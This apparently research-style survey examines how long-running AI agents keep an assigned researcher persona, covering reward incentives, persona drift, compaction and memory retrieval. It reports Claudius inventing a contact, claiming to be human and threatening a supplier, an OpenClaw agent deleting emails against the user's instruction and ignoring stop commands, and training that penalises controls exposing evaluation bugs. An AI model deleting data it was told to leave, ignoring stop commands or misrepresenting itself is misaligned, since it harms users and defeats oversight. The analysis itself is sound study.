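In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, and a program or another model scores each attempt. If the task is to fix a bug, for example, the program might run a set of tests and give a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 if they don't. A simple rule for updating the model is

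$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\big(R(\tau) - \bar{R}\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)$$

Here $\tau$ is one attempt, $R(\tau)$ is its reward, and $\bar{R}$ is the average reward for attempts at the same task. $\pi_\theta(\tau)$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ produces what it wrote in that attempt, and $\eta$ sets the size of the update. The update makes attempts that score above average more likely, including everything the model did in them, and makes attempts that score below average less likely.

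A reward of this kind depends only on the result, so an attempt that passes the tests gets a 1 whether it is in Okerlund's voice or the assistant's. Developers could also reward staying in character, as Abdulhai and colleagues did with simulated patients and students, but those who want working code have little reason to.

Okerlund's rule of abandoning a line of work after two failed replications would do badly in agentic training. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of getting an experiment to work on each attempt. It succeeds 51% of the time if it stops after two attempts and 83% if it makes up to five, so training favors persistence. That makes sense for training tasks, which usually have a solution, but many research ideas are wrong. If an effect doesn't exist and each attempt has a 5% chance of seeming to show it, the chance of a false positive is about 10% after two attempts and 40% after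 ten.

Training could favor or discourage her shuffled-label control, depending on how the task is scored. Suppose the agent's task is to raise accuracy, and a bug in the evaluation code inflates it. If the scoring program uses the same code, a control that exposes the bug can only reduce the agent's reward. If the program uses separate code and new data, an agent that finds the bug early is more likely to succeed, and training will favor controls.

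The specification has to override what the model would do without it. In the invented figures given earlier, the no-persona model drops a line of work after two failures 10% of the time and Okerlund does so 95% of the time, so the specification has to multiply the odds of stopping by 171. It has to raise the rate of running the control from 60% to 98%, which multiplies the odds by about 33. Suppose that by step 400 each factor has shrunk to its square root. The emulation would still run the control 90% of the time, but it would drop a failed line of work only 59% of the time. If the specification weakens evenly, the emulation will drift most on the rules that go most against its training.

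### Whether a persona changes what an agent does

No one seems to have published a test of whether an assigned persona affects when an agent gives up or how much checking it does. The closest study is *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026), which gave models the persona of someone who isn't a programmer and asked them for code. Depending on the model, the response could be hedged code or a refusal, although the persona didn't require either.

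Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested choices more directly in *AgentPersonaBench*. They gave models invented profiles with hundreds of attributes, then set tasks in which the right action depended on attributes that the instructions never mentioned. For instance, an agent playing a vegan had to order from a mock restaurant website, and a program checked the order. In another task, the agent had to write a function as a programmer who used no comments, indented by two spaces and avoided error handling, even though the task invited it.

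Of the 20 models tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, passing 84.7% of the 2,460 tasks. GPT-6 Astra passed 82.1%, and the weakest model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, passed 50.5%. So a good current model usually acts on a trait that only the system prompt mentions.

Survey answers didn't always predict behavior. Astra passed 119 single-trait scenarios presented as a survey, but failed 17 of them when it had to operate a desktop app. GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model, failed 37 of 120. Some of these failures probably came from trouble using the app rather than from losing the trait. *Consistent but Biased* (2026), a study of personas in simulated clinical decisions, cites other comparisons in which models' self-reported traits didn't match their behavior.

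The errands were also short, so they measured fidelity at the start of a run, not drift. An agent can follow a preference for vegan meals or two-space indentation and still finish its task, whereas Okerlund's replication rule sometimes requires it to leave the task unfinished.

Personas can also change how well an agent performs. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026) gave agents demographic identities unrelated to their tasks. GPT-4o mini's scores fell by up to 19% with racial personas, though scores on operating-system and database tasks usually changed by only 2% to 5%. Those technical tasks are the closest to a research agent's work, but a stable success rate doesn't show whether the agent worked the same way.

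The wording of the specification seems to matter. In *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026), the story framing a task explained 5 to 31 times more of the variation in agents' behavior than the persona did. The persona effects that carried over to new settings came from descriptions tied to an action the agent could take, such as "prefers conversation" when it could choose to talk. For Okerlund, "repeats the experiment with shuffled labels before believing a result" would probably work better than "rigorous".

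### Fifty-seven coding sessions

Ding and colleagues measured drift over much longer runs than the conversation studies did. Their benchmark, CONTEXTECHO, uses 57 real sessions donated by 29 people who had used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI for their own work. Nobody had assigned the agents a character, so the persona under test was the default assistant. The sessions weren't fully autonomous either. The one the researchers studied most closely had 1,242 user turns and 9,643 steps. (They count each message as a step, so a tool call and its result probably count as two.)

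For each measurement, the researchers copied a transcript up to some point, asked the model a question in the copy, and then discarded the copy. The full set has 25 questions, but the main results use five about coding, including "What's your favorite programming language and why?" and "Do you ever get tired of helping with bugs?" A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored each answer from 0 to 3. An answer got a 3 if it hedged as an assistant normally would, for example by saying the model has no personal preferences. It got a 0 if it made a personal claim with no hedge, such as naming Python and praising its instant feedback loop.

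The *drift gap* for model $M$ at point $t$ is

$$\Delta(t, M) = J_{\text{filler}}(t, M) - J_{\text{real}}(t, M)$$

where $J_{\text{real}}$ is the average score after the real session and $J_{\text{filler}}$ is the average after the length-matched filler described earlier. A positive gap means that the model hedged less after real work than after filler.

The researchers tested 23 models from 10 organizations on the representative session, nearly all of them at 12 points between steps 100 and 8,800. For 17 of the 23, the average gap was at least 0.30. The largest was 1.00 for Kimi K2.6, though that model was tested at only one point, and the smallest was −0.15 for Command R7B. Whether a model had reasoning training didn't predict its gap, and neither did its developer. Four models show the range:

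| Model | Score after filler | Score after real session | Drift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.63 | 1.98 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |

Llama and Opus 4.1 both had a gap near zero, but only Llama kept the assistant's usual hedging. Opus 4.1 already stated preferences freely after filler, so its score had little room to fall. Ding and colleagues call the absence of drift in Opus 4.1 the most pressing open question, and its low starting score may be part of the answer.

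The models changed mostly in whether they expressed opinions and experiences. Among six of the models that drifted, the gap was 0.61 for the coding questions but only 0.09 for questions like "Who are you?" Answers to factual questions, such as what the capital of France is, didn't change. Sonnet 4.5 also showed a gap in a manuscript-writing session (0.37) and in a session of other document work (0.62), so the effect isn't specific to code.

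### Early drift and the effect of compaction

The gap appeared early. Ding and colleagues tested four Claude models at eight points in the first 1,500 steps of the representative session. Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after a single step. Haiku 4.5 reached 0.64 by step 5 and Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.68 by step 25, while Opus 4.1 stayed near zero throughout. The gap did not grow steadily over the thousands of steps that followed.

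To see whether this pattern was general, the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 5 on all 57 sessions, at ten evenly spaced points in each and around every compaction. The average gap was 0.165, or 5.5% of the scale. It was already present at the first point and slightly smaller in the last third of a session than in the first third.

In this analysis, the models read a fixed-length window of each session, so their context didn't grow as the session went on, which could have hidden a gradual increase. The researchers repeated the test with the whole transcript and found a change of only 0.01 from beginning to end, but the 95% interval of −0.17 to 0.18 doesn't rule out the gap doubling.

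Across the 57 sessions, 169 compactions changed the gap by an average of −0.03, with an interval from −0.074 to 0.019. Ding and colleagues had decided in advance to treat anything within 0.08 of zero as no change. That margin is about half the average gap, so the result rules out a full reset on average, but a typical compaction could still remove up to 45% of the drift.

In the representative session, a full reset could also have been too brief to detect, because the researchers took the later measurement 100 steps after each compaction. Haiku 4.5 or Sonnet 4.6 could have drifted again by then. These sessions also don't show whether a summary keeps the details of a persona specification, because none of them had one.

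In September 2026, the researchers added three newer models. Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, the largest in the study, while Claude Fable 5.1 had a gap of 0.16 and GPT-6 had 0.01. The previous Opus model they had tested, Opus 4.8, had a gap of only 0.04, so a result for one model is a poor guide to its successor.

### What a reminder restored

A 78-token exchange inserted before the question largely reversed the drift, raising Sonnet 5's average score from 1.54 to 2.91 in a sample of ten sessions. The exchange told the model that it had no aesthetic preferences, so much of the gain may come from the model following a new instruction. Similar exchanges that didn't mention identity, such as a request to convert kilometers to meters, still raised the score to between 1.90 and 2.16.

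The reminder still worked about 100 messages later, and slightly better in a recent user message than in the system prompt. Repeating the full persona text had helped the simulated students of Leins and colleagues much less. One difference is that this reminder was meant to return the model to the character its developer had trained, while the persona text was meant to keep it away from that character. If this difference explains the results, reminders will help an emulation of Okerlund less than they help the default assistant.

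The drift affected some outputs more than others. At one late point, when asked for a single-line command with no introduction, Sonnet 4.6 wrote 13.8 times as much after the real session as after filler. When the instruction specified the exact output, the length didn't change. A tool call in a fixed format also leaves little room for a person's way of speaking, so a log of tool calls might look normal even after an emulation had stopped sounding like Okerlund.

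### How strong the evidence is

Ding and colleagues used five judge models to score Sonnet 5's answers from the 57 sessions, and the gap ranged from −0.116 with a GPT judge to 0.166 with Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. Combining all five judges gave a gap of 0.037, about 1% of the scale, and combining only the Sonnet and GPT judges gave a gap indistinguishable from zero. The evidence for other models is stronger. Scores from every judge showed more drift in Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 than in Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. Qwen3 32B had a gap of 0.469, and the gap was positive in all 57 sessions.

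The shift was also about the same when the researchers shuffled the real session or replaced it with an unrelated one. Together with the gap after one step, this suggests that the models were adopting a manner suited to technical work rather than gradually losing the assistant persona over hours of work. They may also have been copying the transcript's style, since Claude Code transcripts produced about twice as much drift as Codex transcripts in the same model. In the representative session, every model read a transcript generated by Claude, and the study didn't test drift in sessions that each model had produced itself.

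The filler also had an effect. The gap was 0.684 when measured against an empty context, about four times the 0.165 measured against filler. If the two figures are comparable, about three-quarters of the change from an empty context also occurred with meaningless text.

Some of the answers that count as drift could be reasonable. One of the five questions is "Have you ever debugged a really frustrating problem?" A model whose context contains hours of debugging has some reason to answer with a plain yes, but a hedged answer scores higher. Another answer scored only 1, although it recommended Python because that suited the project in the transcript, which is a response to evidence rather than drift.

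### Less hedging and reversion

Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that characters used phrases like "As an AI" more often as they faded, while Ding and colleagues found that the assistant itself hedged less after real work. Both can be true because the assistant can change while a character drifts toward it. An emulated researcher that reverts during a long run may therefore come to resemble an assistant that has been coding for hours rather than one answering its first question.

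This could hide the loss of Okerlund's character, because she has firm opinions and writes short declarative sentences, and an assistant that has stopped hedging also states its opinions plainly. A judge who looked only at register might conclude that the emulation had kept her character or even improved. A better test would be whether the emulation still gives her specific reason for distrusting the benchmark.

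Ding and colleagues' results also seem to conflict with those of Lu and colleagues, who found that coding conversations of up to 15 turns kept models within the assistant's usual range. Ding and colleagues point to their much longer sessions, but length can't be the whole explanation, because some models drifted within 25 steps. The two studies also measured different things. When Ding and colleagues steered Qwen 3 32B along the Assistant Axis, its activations moved back toward the assistant, but it didn't go back to hedging its answers. So a model can apparently stay close to the assistant on that axis and still name a favorite programming language.

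### A shopkeeper that claimed to be human

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose products, set prices and talked to customers. It was instructed to make a profit and told that it was a digital agent. It kept notes because the full history was too long for its context.

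On March 31, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, but there was no such person. When an employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service. During the night it claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' home address. The next morning it promised to deliver products while wearing a blazer and tie. After employees objected that a language model can't do that, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff.

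The episode ended when Claudius noticed that it was April Fools' Day. Its notes recorded a meeting with security that never took place. At this meeting, it supposedly learned that someone had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was a person. Claudius gave employees this explanation and went back to normal.

Anthropic says it doesn't understand what triggered the confusion. One possibility is that the agent built on its own inventions, as the larger models studied by Choi and colleagues did with their made-up memories. Claudius moved away from both its instructions and the default assistant, so this was not reversion. It was a single incident without a control, and Claudius was playing a job role, not a particular person. The same error could be harder to notice in an emulation of Okerlund. She does attend meetings, so an invented meeting with a colleague might go into the notes and become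 a reason for later decisions.

Claudius also failed to act like the profit-seeking owner in its instructions. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and let customers talk it into discounts. After an employee questioned giving a staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff, it announced that it would eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic suggests that training as a helpful assistant may have made the model too willing to agree to requests. If so, the case suggests that a trained habit may override an instruction, but it doesn't show that rewards for finishing tasks override a persona, because the habit here was pleasing people at the expense of the task.

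In December, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reported on a second phase that used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, with better tools and a second agent as chief executive. The shop became more profitable, and discounts fell by about 80%. But the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. The two agents also sometimes talked all night about "eternal transcendence", much like the copies of Claude that settled into spiritual conversation. The chief executive ran on the same model as Claudius, and Anthropic thinks it shared many of the same blind spots.

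One of the most effective changes required Claudius to check both price and delivery time with its research tools before quoting either. An emulation could use the same approach, with a scaffold that counts failed replications and blocks a third attempt. Following the rule would then not depend on how well the model stayed in character, but the scaffold would cover only the decisions that someone had thought to write rules for.

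## What is lost when a long run is summarized

By step 400, an Okerlund emulation will have made judgments that aren't in its persona specification, such as which of its own results it doubts and why. At first, these judgments exist only in its context, so compaction can erase them.

### How compaction works

Anthropic's *Compaction* describes the process for developers whose own software sends requests to Claude:

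1. The developer sets a trigger, which is 150,000 tokens by default.
2. When the input passes the trigger, Claude writes a summary of the conversation.
3. Claude continues its work from the summary.
4. On later requests, the server drops every message that came before the summary.

The default instruction is for Claude to write down anything that would help it continue the task, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." Developers can replace this instruction with their own. No message stays word for word unless the developer pauses the process after the summary and puts recent messages back. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* now recommends a newer method, in which the developer's software decides when to compact and can keep the latest turns unchanged. Neither method changes the system prompt, because the developer sends it separately with every request.

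According to Anthropic, Claude Code also reloads its main instruction file from disk after a compaction and re-reads up to five recently modified files, though it restores only the path of a file longer than 5,000 tokens. Instruction files in subfolders, which load only when the agent works there, are summarized with everything else. The summarizer could therefore paraphrase a persona specification stored in a subfolder.

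OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal AI agents, keeps recent messages and summarizes older ones. Its *Session management deep dive* lists a setting that keeps the latest 20,000 tokens. Each time the program summarizes again, its built-in summarizer condenses the previous summary together with newer messages, so a judgment from early in a run soon remains only in a summary that has itself been summarized.

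OpenAI's server can compact a run at a threshold or on request, but it returns an encrypted item that isn't meant for people to read. Developers would have to question the model to find out which judgments survived. Justin3go's *Shedding Heavy Memories* (2026), a programmer's account of several coding agents, describes another method, which OpenAI's Codex uses when it compacts on the user's computer. Codex keeps recent user messages, up to about 20,000 tokens, and asks a model to summarize the work for the model that will continue it. In an autonomous run, almost none of the text comes from a user, so this method would keep the original assignment, but the emulation's own conclusions would survive only if the summary included them.

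### The specification and the judgments

A scaffold can reinsert the persona specification unchanged after every compaction. Okerlund's 20% credence and her rule about failed replications would then be as exact after the sixth summary as at the start. In Fraile Navarro's tests, reinserting the description restored the Paul persona every time.

Compaction could even strengthen the specification. A 500-token description is 0.3% of a 150,000-token context and 2.5% of the 20,000 tokens that might remain afterward. If falling attention causes some of the drift, the general traits should recover a little each time. (Ding and colleagues found almost no average change after compaction, but they measured only the default assistant's register.)

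The scaffold has no master copy of the judgments the emulation makes during the run. Suppose the emulation decides at step 150 that a dataset is contaminated, except for the part collected before 2020, and that it would use that part only as a last resort. Nobody could have put this judgment in the specification beforehand, so it survives only if the summary or a note contains it.

An agent can recover some of what a summary drops. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) notes that aggressive summaries also compress an agent's newest insights, which it must then use time and tokens to rediscover. An agent can recover an error message by running the script again. But if an emulation has drifted since step 150, it may reach a different verdict when it looks at the same dataset again, with no record of its earlier one.

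Compaction also removes most of the emulation's own writing. Pages of short declarative sentences had given it a style to follow, and a summary in neutral prose gives it a different style to follow.

### Why a useful summary omits hedges

*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) surveyed 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems and found that most call for decisions and next steps. A decision usually leads to the same next step whether or not the summary includes the reason for it. The reason matters later if circumstances change, an exception matters only when its case comes up, and a hedge matters when new evidence arrives. A summarizer that selects sentences by whether they help with the next few steps will tend to drop reasons, exceptions and hedges, because they usually don't help with those steps.

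Shortening text also tends to make it generic. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) calls this *brevity bias*. It cites earlier work in which a model repeatedly rewrote prompts for generating software tests, and they converged on near-identical instructions such as "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected". A summary could similarly reduce Okerlund's shuffled-label control to "validate results carefully", which would also describe a colleague who has never run that control.

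The summarizer may also add things. In an example from *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, a user asked an agent to send a friend some movie titles "as per their request". The summarizer recorded the next step as sending the list of movies, and the agent then sent every title it had found, including ones the friend hadn't asked for. After compaction, the agent couldn't distinguish a plan the summarizer had made up from an established fact. Similarly, an emulation of Okerlund could inherit a plan she would have rejected and treat it as her own.

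### An invented example

Both of the following texts are invented. Here are the emulation's notes before compaction:

> The trick gained 1.8 points on the small model, but I don't believe it yet. I ran the shuffled-label control three times. Two runs came out at chance and the third crashed. I give the trick only a 25% chance of working on the large model, because the whole gain comes from one data source. The first replication failed with the right settings, so it counts. I'll stop if another one fails. I left out the multiple-choice benchmark. If someone needs it for comparison, it should appear with the answers-only program's score beside it.

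And here is a summary that follows the usual instructions:

> The trick improves the small model by 1.8 points, and the shuffled-label control passed. One replication did not reproduce the gain, which may depend on the data source. The next steps are to adjust the settings and rerun the replication, then test the trick on the large model, and to evaluate it on standard benchmarks.

A competent engineer could take over from this summary, and most of it is accurate. But it reports two good control runs out of three as a pass, omits the 25%, and replaces the reason for that figure with a general remark about data. The plan to adjust the settings contradicts the finding that they were right. It also makes the next attempt look like a new experiment, so if that fails too, the emulation may not count it as the second failure.

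The specification would still contain the replication rule and the reason for distrusting the benchmark, so an emulation that reads both texts might object to "standard benchmarks", but it could not know about the crashed control run.

### Loss over repeated summaries

If a detail has the same chance $p$ of surviving each compaction, and the compactions are independent, its chance of surviving $n$ of them is

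$$S_n = p^n, \qquad S_6 = 0.9^6 \approx 0.53$$

If each summary keeps nine details out of ten, only about half of the details from the start of the run would be left after six summaries, even though the summarizer might look reliable when a single summary is checked. If the context is summarized each time it reaches 150,000 tokens, and 20,000 tokens remain afterward, the sixth summary would come after about 800,000 tokens.

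A rule's chance of surviving seems to change from one compaction to the next. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested four frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with five compaction methods on long tasks. On average, about one of three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. About half of the rules that survived the first compaction therefore also survived the next nine, an average survival rate of roughly 93% per compaction, compared with about 67% for the first.

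Some rules may be easier to keep, or a rule that has its own line in one summary may be easy to copy into the next. In either case, a given detail is most likely to be lost in its first compaction. An emulation keeps making new judgments, so some of them will be at that stage throughout the run.

Less prominent instructions survive much less often. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) studied *side constraints*, a class of user requirements that compaction often drops. In natural records of coding agents at work, no summarizer it tested kept more than 28.6% of them. Side constraints were more likely to survive if the user repeated them, stated them late in the context or worded them directly and strictly. Scientists usually don't express doubts in any of these ways. Okerlund, for example, might remark once, in the middle of a long analysis, that she wouldn't lean too heavily on a result.

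*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) investigated the cause of such losses in simulated worlds where the researchers knew what an agent ought to pass on. Each agent in a chain left a short note for the next, and all six models lost something at the handoff. A chain of eight agents ended up about where a single agent had been after four "lives". Most of the loss arose because each agent wrote its note from the previous note. When the writer could read the full record, the same kind of note recovered most of what had been lost. The limit on the note's length explained only part of the loss, and changing agents wasn't the cause.

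An older study, *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), compared this process to the children's game of telephone and studied it mainly through chains of translations. In an agent run, unlike in the game, the scaffold can save the original messages, so each new summary could draw on them as well as on the last summary. The 800,000 tokens in the example above would fit into the 1-million-token context of some current models, but if the record were too long to fit, the summarizer would have to search it for the relevant parts.

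### Context collapse

Loss can also be sudden. Zhang and colleagues call this *context collapse*. In their example, a model kept a memory of lessons from earlier tasks and rewrote all of it after each new one. At step 60 the memory contained 18,282 tokens, and the model's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model rewrote the memory as 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved with no memory.

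This was a single case study, so it doesn't show how often such collapses happen. It also involved a memory carried between tasks, whereas compaction summarizes one run. But in both processes, a model rewrites all its accumulated information at once, and nothing in the procedure stops the new version from being far too short.

If each compaction had a 10% chance of collapsing the summary and erasing every detail, and otherwise erased nothing, any given detail would have a 53% chance of surviving six compactions. All the details would survive or disappear together, and someone would probably notice the collapse because the summary would be only 122 tokens long. If each detail instead has its own independent 10% chance of disappearing at each compaction, its chance of surviving six is still 53%, but the chance that ten details all survive is about 0.2%, and every summary along the way looks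 normal.

### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, reported that her OpenClaw agent had lost an instruction during compaction. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), she says she told the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". Goldman (2026) reports in *Fortune* that this had worked for weeks in a test inbox. Yue's real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent began deleting emails. It ignored several messages telling it to stop, so she ran to the computer to shut it down.

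Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* describes the loss as a huge chunk. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails and attributes the compaction explanation to Yue.

Her explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. She told another user that she had already deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, and that she might have missed one. Losing the original instruction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after she told it to stop.

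The agent wasn't simulating anyone when it lost the user's instruction. But that instruction, like many of a scientist's judgments, attached a restriction to a task. A summary that kept the task and dropped the restriction would have been mostly accurate, but it would have left the agent free to do what Yue had forbidden.

In a guide, VelvetShark, an OpenClaw maintainer, recommends putting lasting rules in the agent's instruction and memory files because these survive compaction, unlike instructions typed in chat. VelvetShark warns that a prompt can't enforce a rule, so users who need real safety should also restrict what the agent's tools can do.

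### Storing judgments separately

The simplest remedy is to change the summarization instruction. For an Okerlund emulation, the instruction could require the model to copy word for word every credence, the reasons behind it and the number of failed replications. OpenClaw can also prompt an agent to save important notes to disk shortly before compaction. Both methods depend on the model identifying which of its judgments will matter.

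ACE, a system by Zhang and colleagues, avoids rewriting the whole memory. It stores the memory as a list of separate entries, each with an identifier and a count of how often it has helped or harmed. A model proposes new entries and ordinary code adds them to the list, so no single step can shrink the memory to 122 tokens. On agent tasks, ACE scored an average of 10.6% higher than strong baselines. But it removes duplicates by comparing embeddings, so it might merge two entries that differ only in a credence.

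In *Lost in Context Compaction*, a small model reads each user message and records side constraints in a separate registry, which substantially improved their retention. A version for an emulated researcher would need to read the emulation's own output, where it is much harder to tell a lasting judgment from a passing remark. The paper also notes that a model may not comply with a constraint even when its text is still present. The method in *Prune the Summary, Not the History* deletes claims from a summary if the source doesn't support them. It could remove the invented plan to adjust the settings, but it couldn't restore the 25%.

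One system appears to work well with very little in its context. Tewari and Kimko (2026), in *A hierarchical memory architecture overcomes context limits in long-horizon multi-agent computational modeling*, built a team of agents for modeling how drugs act in the body. Its memory has three layers:

- The agent's recent conversation and a scratchpad for exact facts, such as the structure of a file.
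- A structured record of the project's tasks, files and milestones, with a separate log of why the agents took each step.
- A handbook and other reference material that don't change with the project.

The system caps the size of these stores. Across 104 runs, the project record took up a median of 301 tokens of context and at most 4,050.

Tewari and Kimko switched off parts of an agent system one at a time while the agents reproduced a published model of the drug atenolol. Without the scratchpad, which held detailed notes, the work took 60.9 minutes instead of 39.7, but the results fitted the published data about as well ($R^2$ of 0.67, compared with 0.60 for the full system, where 1 is a perfect fit). Without task tracking, an agent fitted the model to the data when its instructions were only to simulate it, which raised $R^2$ to 0.77, the highest in the test.

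This is a counterexample to the idea that a small context must ruin long technical work, but a weak one for emulation. The agents could look up lost facts again in the published paper or their own code, and a person's judgments may have no such source. Okerlund's emulation would most need the log of reasons, but the system summarizes that log too when it grows past 16,000 characters, and none of the reported tests removed only the log.

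These experiments counted users' rules or scored task performance, and none measured the loss of detail specific to one individual. A direct test could copy an emulation just before and just after a compaction and ask both copies about the judgments it had made so far in the run. A fresh emulation given only the persona specification would answer the same questions, to show how many answers could be guessed without the run. If the copy from before the compaction scored 90%, the copy from after it scored 60%, and the fresh emulation scored 40%, the summary would have kept 20 of the 50 points that the run had added.

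## Memory and reflection in long simulations of people

A scaffold can store an agent's whole history outside the context and fetch the few records that seem relevant to the next decision. At step 4,000, an Okerlund emulation could then retrieve the exact words of a remark from step 150, which a summary might not preserve. But the software needs a rule for choosing which records to fetch. Many memory systems also let the agent draw conclusions about its own character and store them next to the facts they came from.

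### The memory stream

The best-known design comes from *Generative Agents* (2023), which put 25 invented characters in a simulated small town. GPT-3.5 wrote everything they said and did. Its context was too small for a character's full history, and summaries made the characters bland. For example, the researchers asked Isabella, a café worker, what she was passionate about. When the model had only a summary of her life, she talked about collaborations and cleanliness. With selected memories instead, she mentioned making people feel welcome and the Valentine's Day party she was planning.

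The *memory stream* is a list of dated records in plain language, such as "Isabella Rodriguez is setting out the pastries". Each character began with a one-paragraph description, which the software split into separate memories and stored in the same list as later events. The researchers called these initial memories starting points and expected the characters' behavior to evolve as new records accumulated. That was fine for townspeople who only had to be believable, but in a simulation of a real person the same process could be drift.

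The design has remained in use much longer than the model. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memory systems still use the design's scoring scheme.

### A worked retrieval score

Before each decision, the software gives every record three numbers:

1. *Recency* is $0.995^h$, where $h$ is the number of simulated hours since the software last retrieved the record.
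2. *Importance* is a rating from 1 to 10, which the model assigns when it creates the record.
3. *Relevance* is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the record and of the current situation.

It rescales each number to run from 0 to 1 across the stream and adds them up:

$$\text{score} = \alpha_1\,\text{recency} + \alpha_2\,\text{importance} + \alpha_3\,\text{relevance}$$

The researchers set all three weights to 1. The highest-scoring records go into the context until it is full.

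Suppose an Okerlund emulation uses this scheme and has to decide whether to report a result on the multiple-choice benchmark. The records below are invented. Across the whole stream, recency runs from 0 to 1, importance from 1 to 10, and cosine similarity from 0.2 to 0.9.

| Record | Hours since last retrieval | Importance | Similarity | Rescaled values | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Okerlund's reason for distrusting the benchmark | 400 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.13 + 0.78 + 0.86 | 1.77 |
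| "Ran the benchmark on the new model" | 2 | 4 | 0.83 | 0.99 + 0.33 + 0.90 | 2.22 |
| "Fixed a file path in the evaluation script" | 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.98 + 0 + 0.43 | 1.41 |

If only one record fits, the model will receive the record of its recent benchmark run but not Okerlund's reason for distrusting the benchmark. Raising the importance of her reason to 10 would increase its score only to 1.99. Her reason would rank first if the software had retrieved it within about the past 105 hours. Each retrieval resets the time since a record was last used, so records in regular use stay near the top while a reason that matters once a month falls in the ranking. A modern context has room for many records, but a long run also produces many records about the benchmark.

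The importance ratings may weaken the persona too. The rating prompt in *Generative Agents* explains the scale with everyday examples, from brushing teeth to a breakup, but doesn't describe the character. The ratings therefore reflect the model's defaults rather than the character's priorities. Okerlund might rate a crashed control run 9 where the model rates it 2, and the emulation would then weight its memories of her work by the default assistant's standards.

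### When a reflection displaces the original words

The characters in the simulated town also wrote *reflections*, which are general conclusions drawn from their memories. The process began whenever the importance ratings of recent events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times per simulated day:

1. The model read the 100 latest records and proposed three questions they could answer, such as what a student named Klaus was passionate about.
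2. The software retrieved records relevant to each question, including earlier reflections.
3. The model wrote five insights and cited the records that supported each one.
4. The software added the insights to the stream as new memories, with pointers to the cited records.

Reflections can improve a simulation. When the researchers asked Klaus whom he would choose to spend an hour with, he first picked a dorm neighbor he often passed but hardly knew. After reflections recorded his passion for research and another student's similar interest, he picked that student.

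But reflections are the model's interpretation of the records, and later reflections can build on earlier ones. For Okerlund, an invented sequence might run like this:

- **Her words in an interview:** "I don't trust that benchmark. A program that never sees the questions gets most of them right."
- **A reflection after the emulation has discussed several benchmarks with a colleague:** "Okerlund is careful about benchmarks."
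- **A later reflection based on the first:** "Okerlund likes to confirm a result on several benchmarks."

Each reflection is a reasonable reading of the records before it, but the last one implies that she would use the benchmark she distrusts. With an importance of 7, a similarity of 0.85 and an age of two hours, it would also outrank the reason she gave in her own words, scoring 2.59 against 1.77. The software ranks every record separately, so the reflection can enter the context without the records it was based on.

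Reflection, unlike compaction, deletes nothing. Her sentence is still in the stream and the reflection points to it, so a scaffold could fetch the cited records along with each reflection. If it doesn't, her words may have no further effect on the emulation's decisions.

*Beyond Memory Leaderboards* describes another early system, Reflexion, in which an agent writes a post-mortem after an attempt and the system adds it to the prompt for the next one. This could interfere with Okerlund's rule about failed replications. She would stop after a second failure, but a note on how to do better next time implies that there will be another attempt.

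### A thousand interviewed people

The most detailed evidence on simulating particular real people comes from a study that used neither reflections nor a long run. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 U.S. adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, took a Big Five test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five published experiments. They repeated these measures two weeks later, which showed how consistent their own answers were.

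A model then answered the same questions as each participant, with different information about the person in its prompt. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5. The table gives results for 150 survey questions. Normalized accuracy is accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency, 79.5%. The last column subtracts the score from always choosing the sample's most common answer. Both are calculated here from the study's averages.

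| Information about the person | Accuracy | Normalized accuracy | Share of possible gain over the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (most common answer) | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| A paragraph the person wrote | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
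| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

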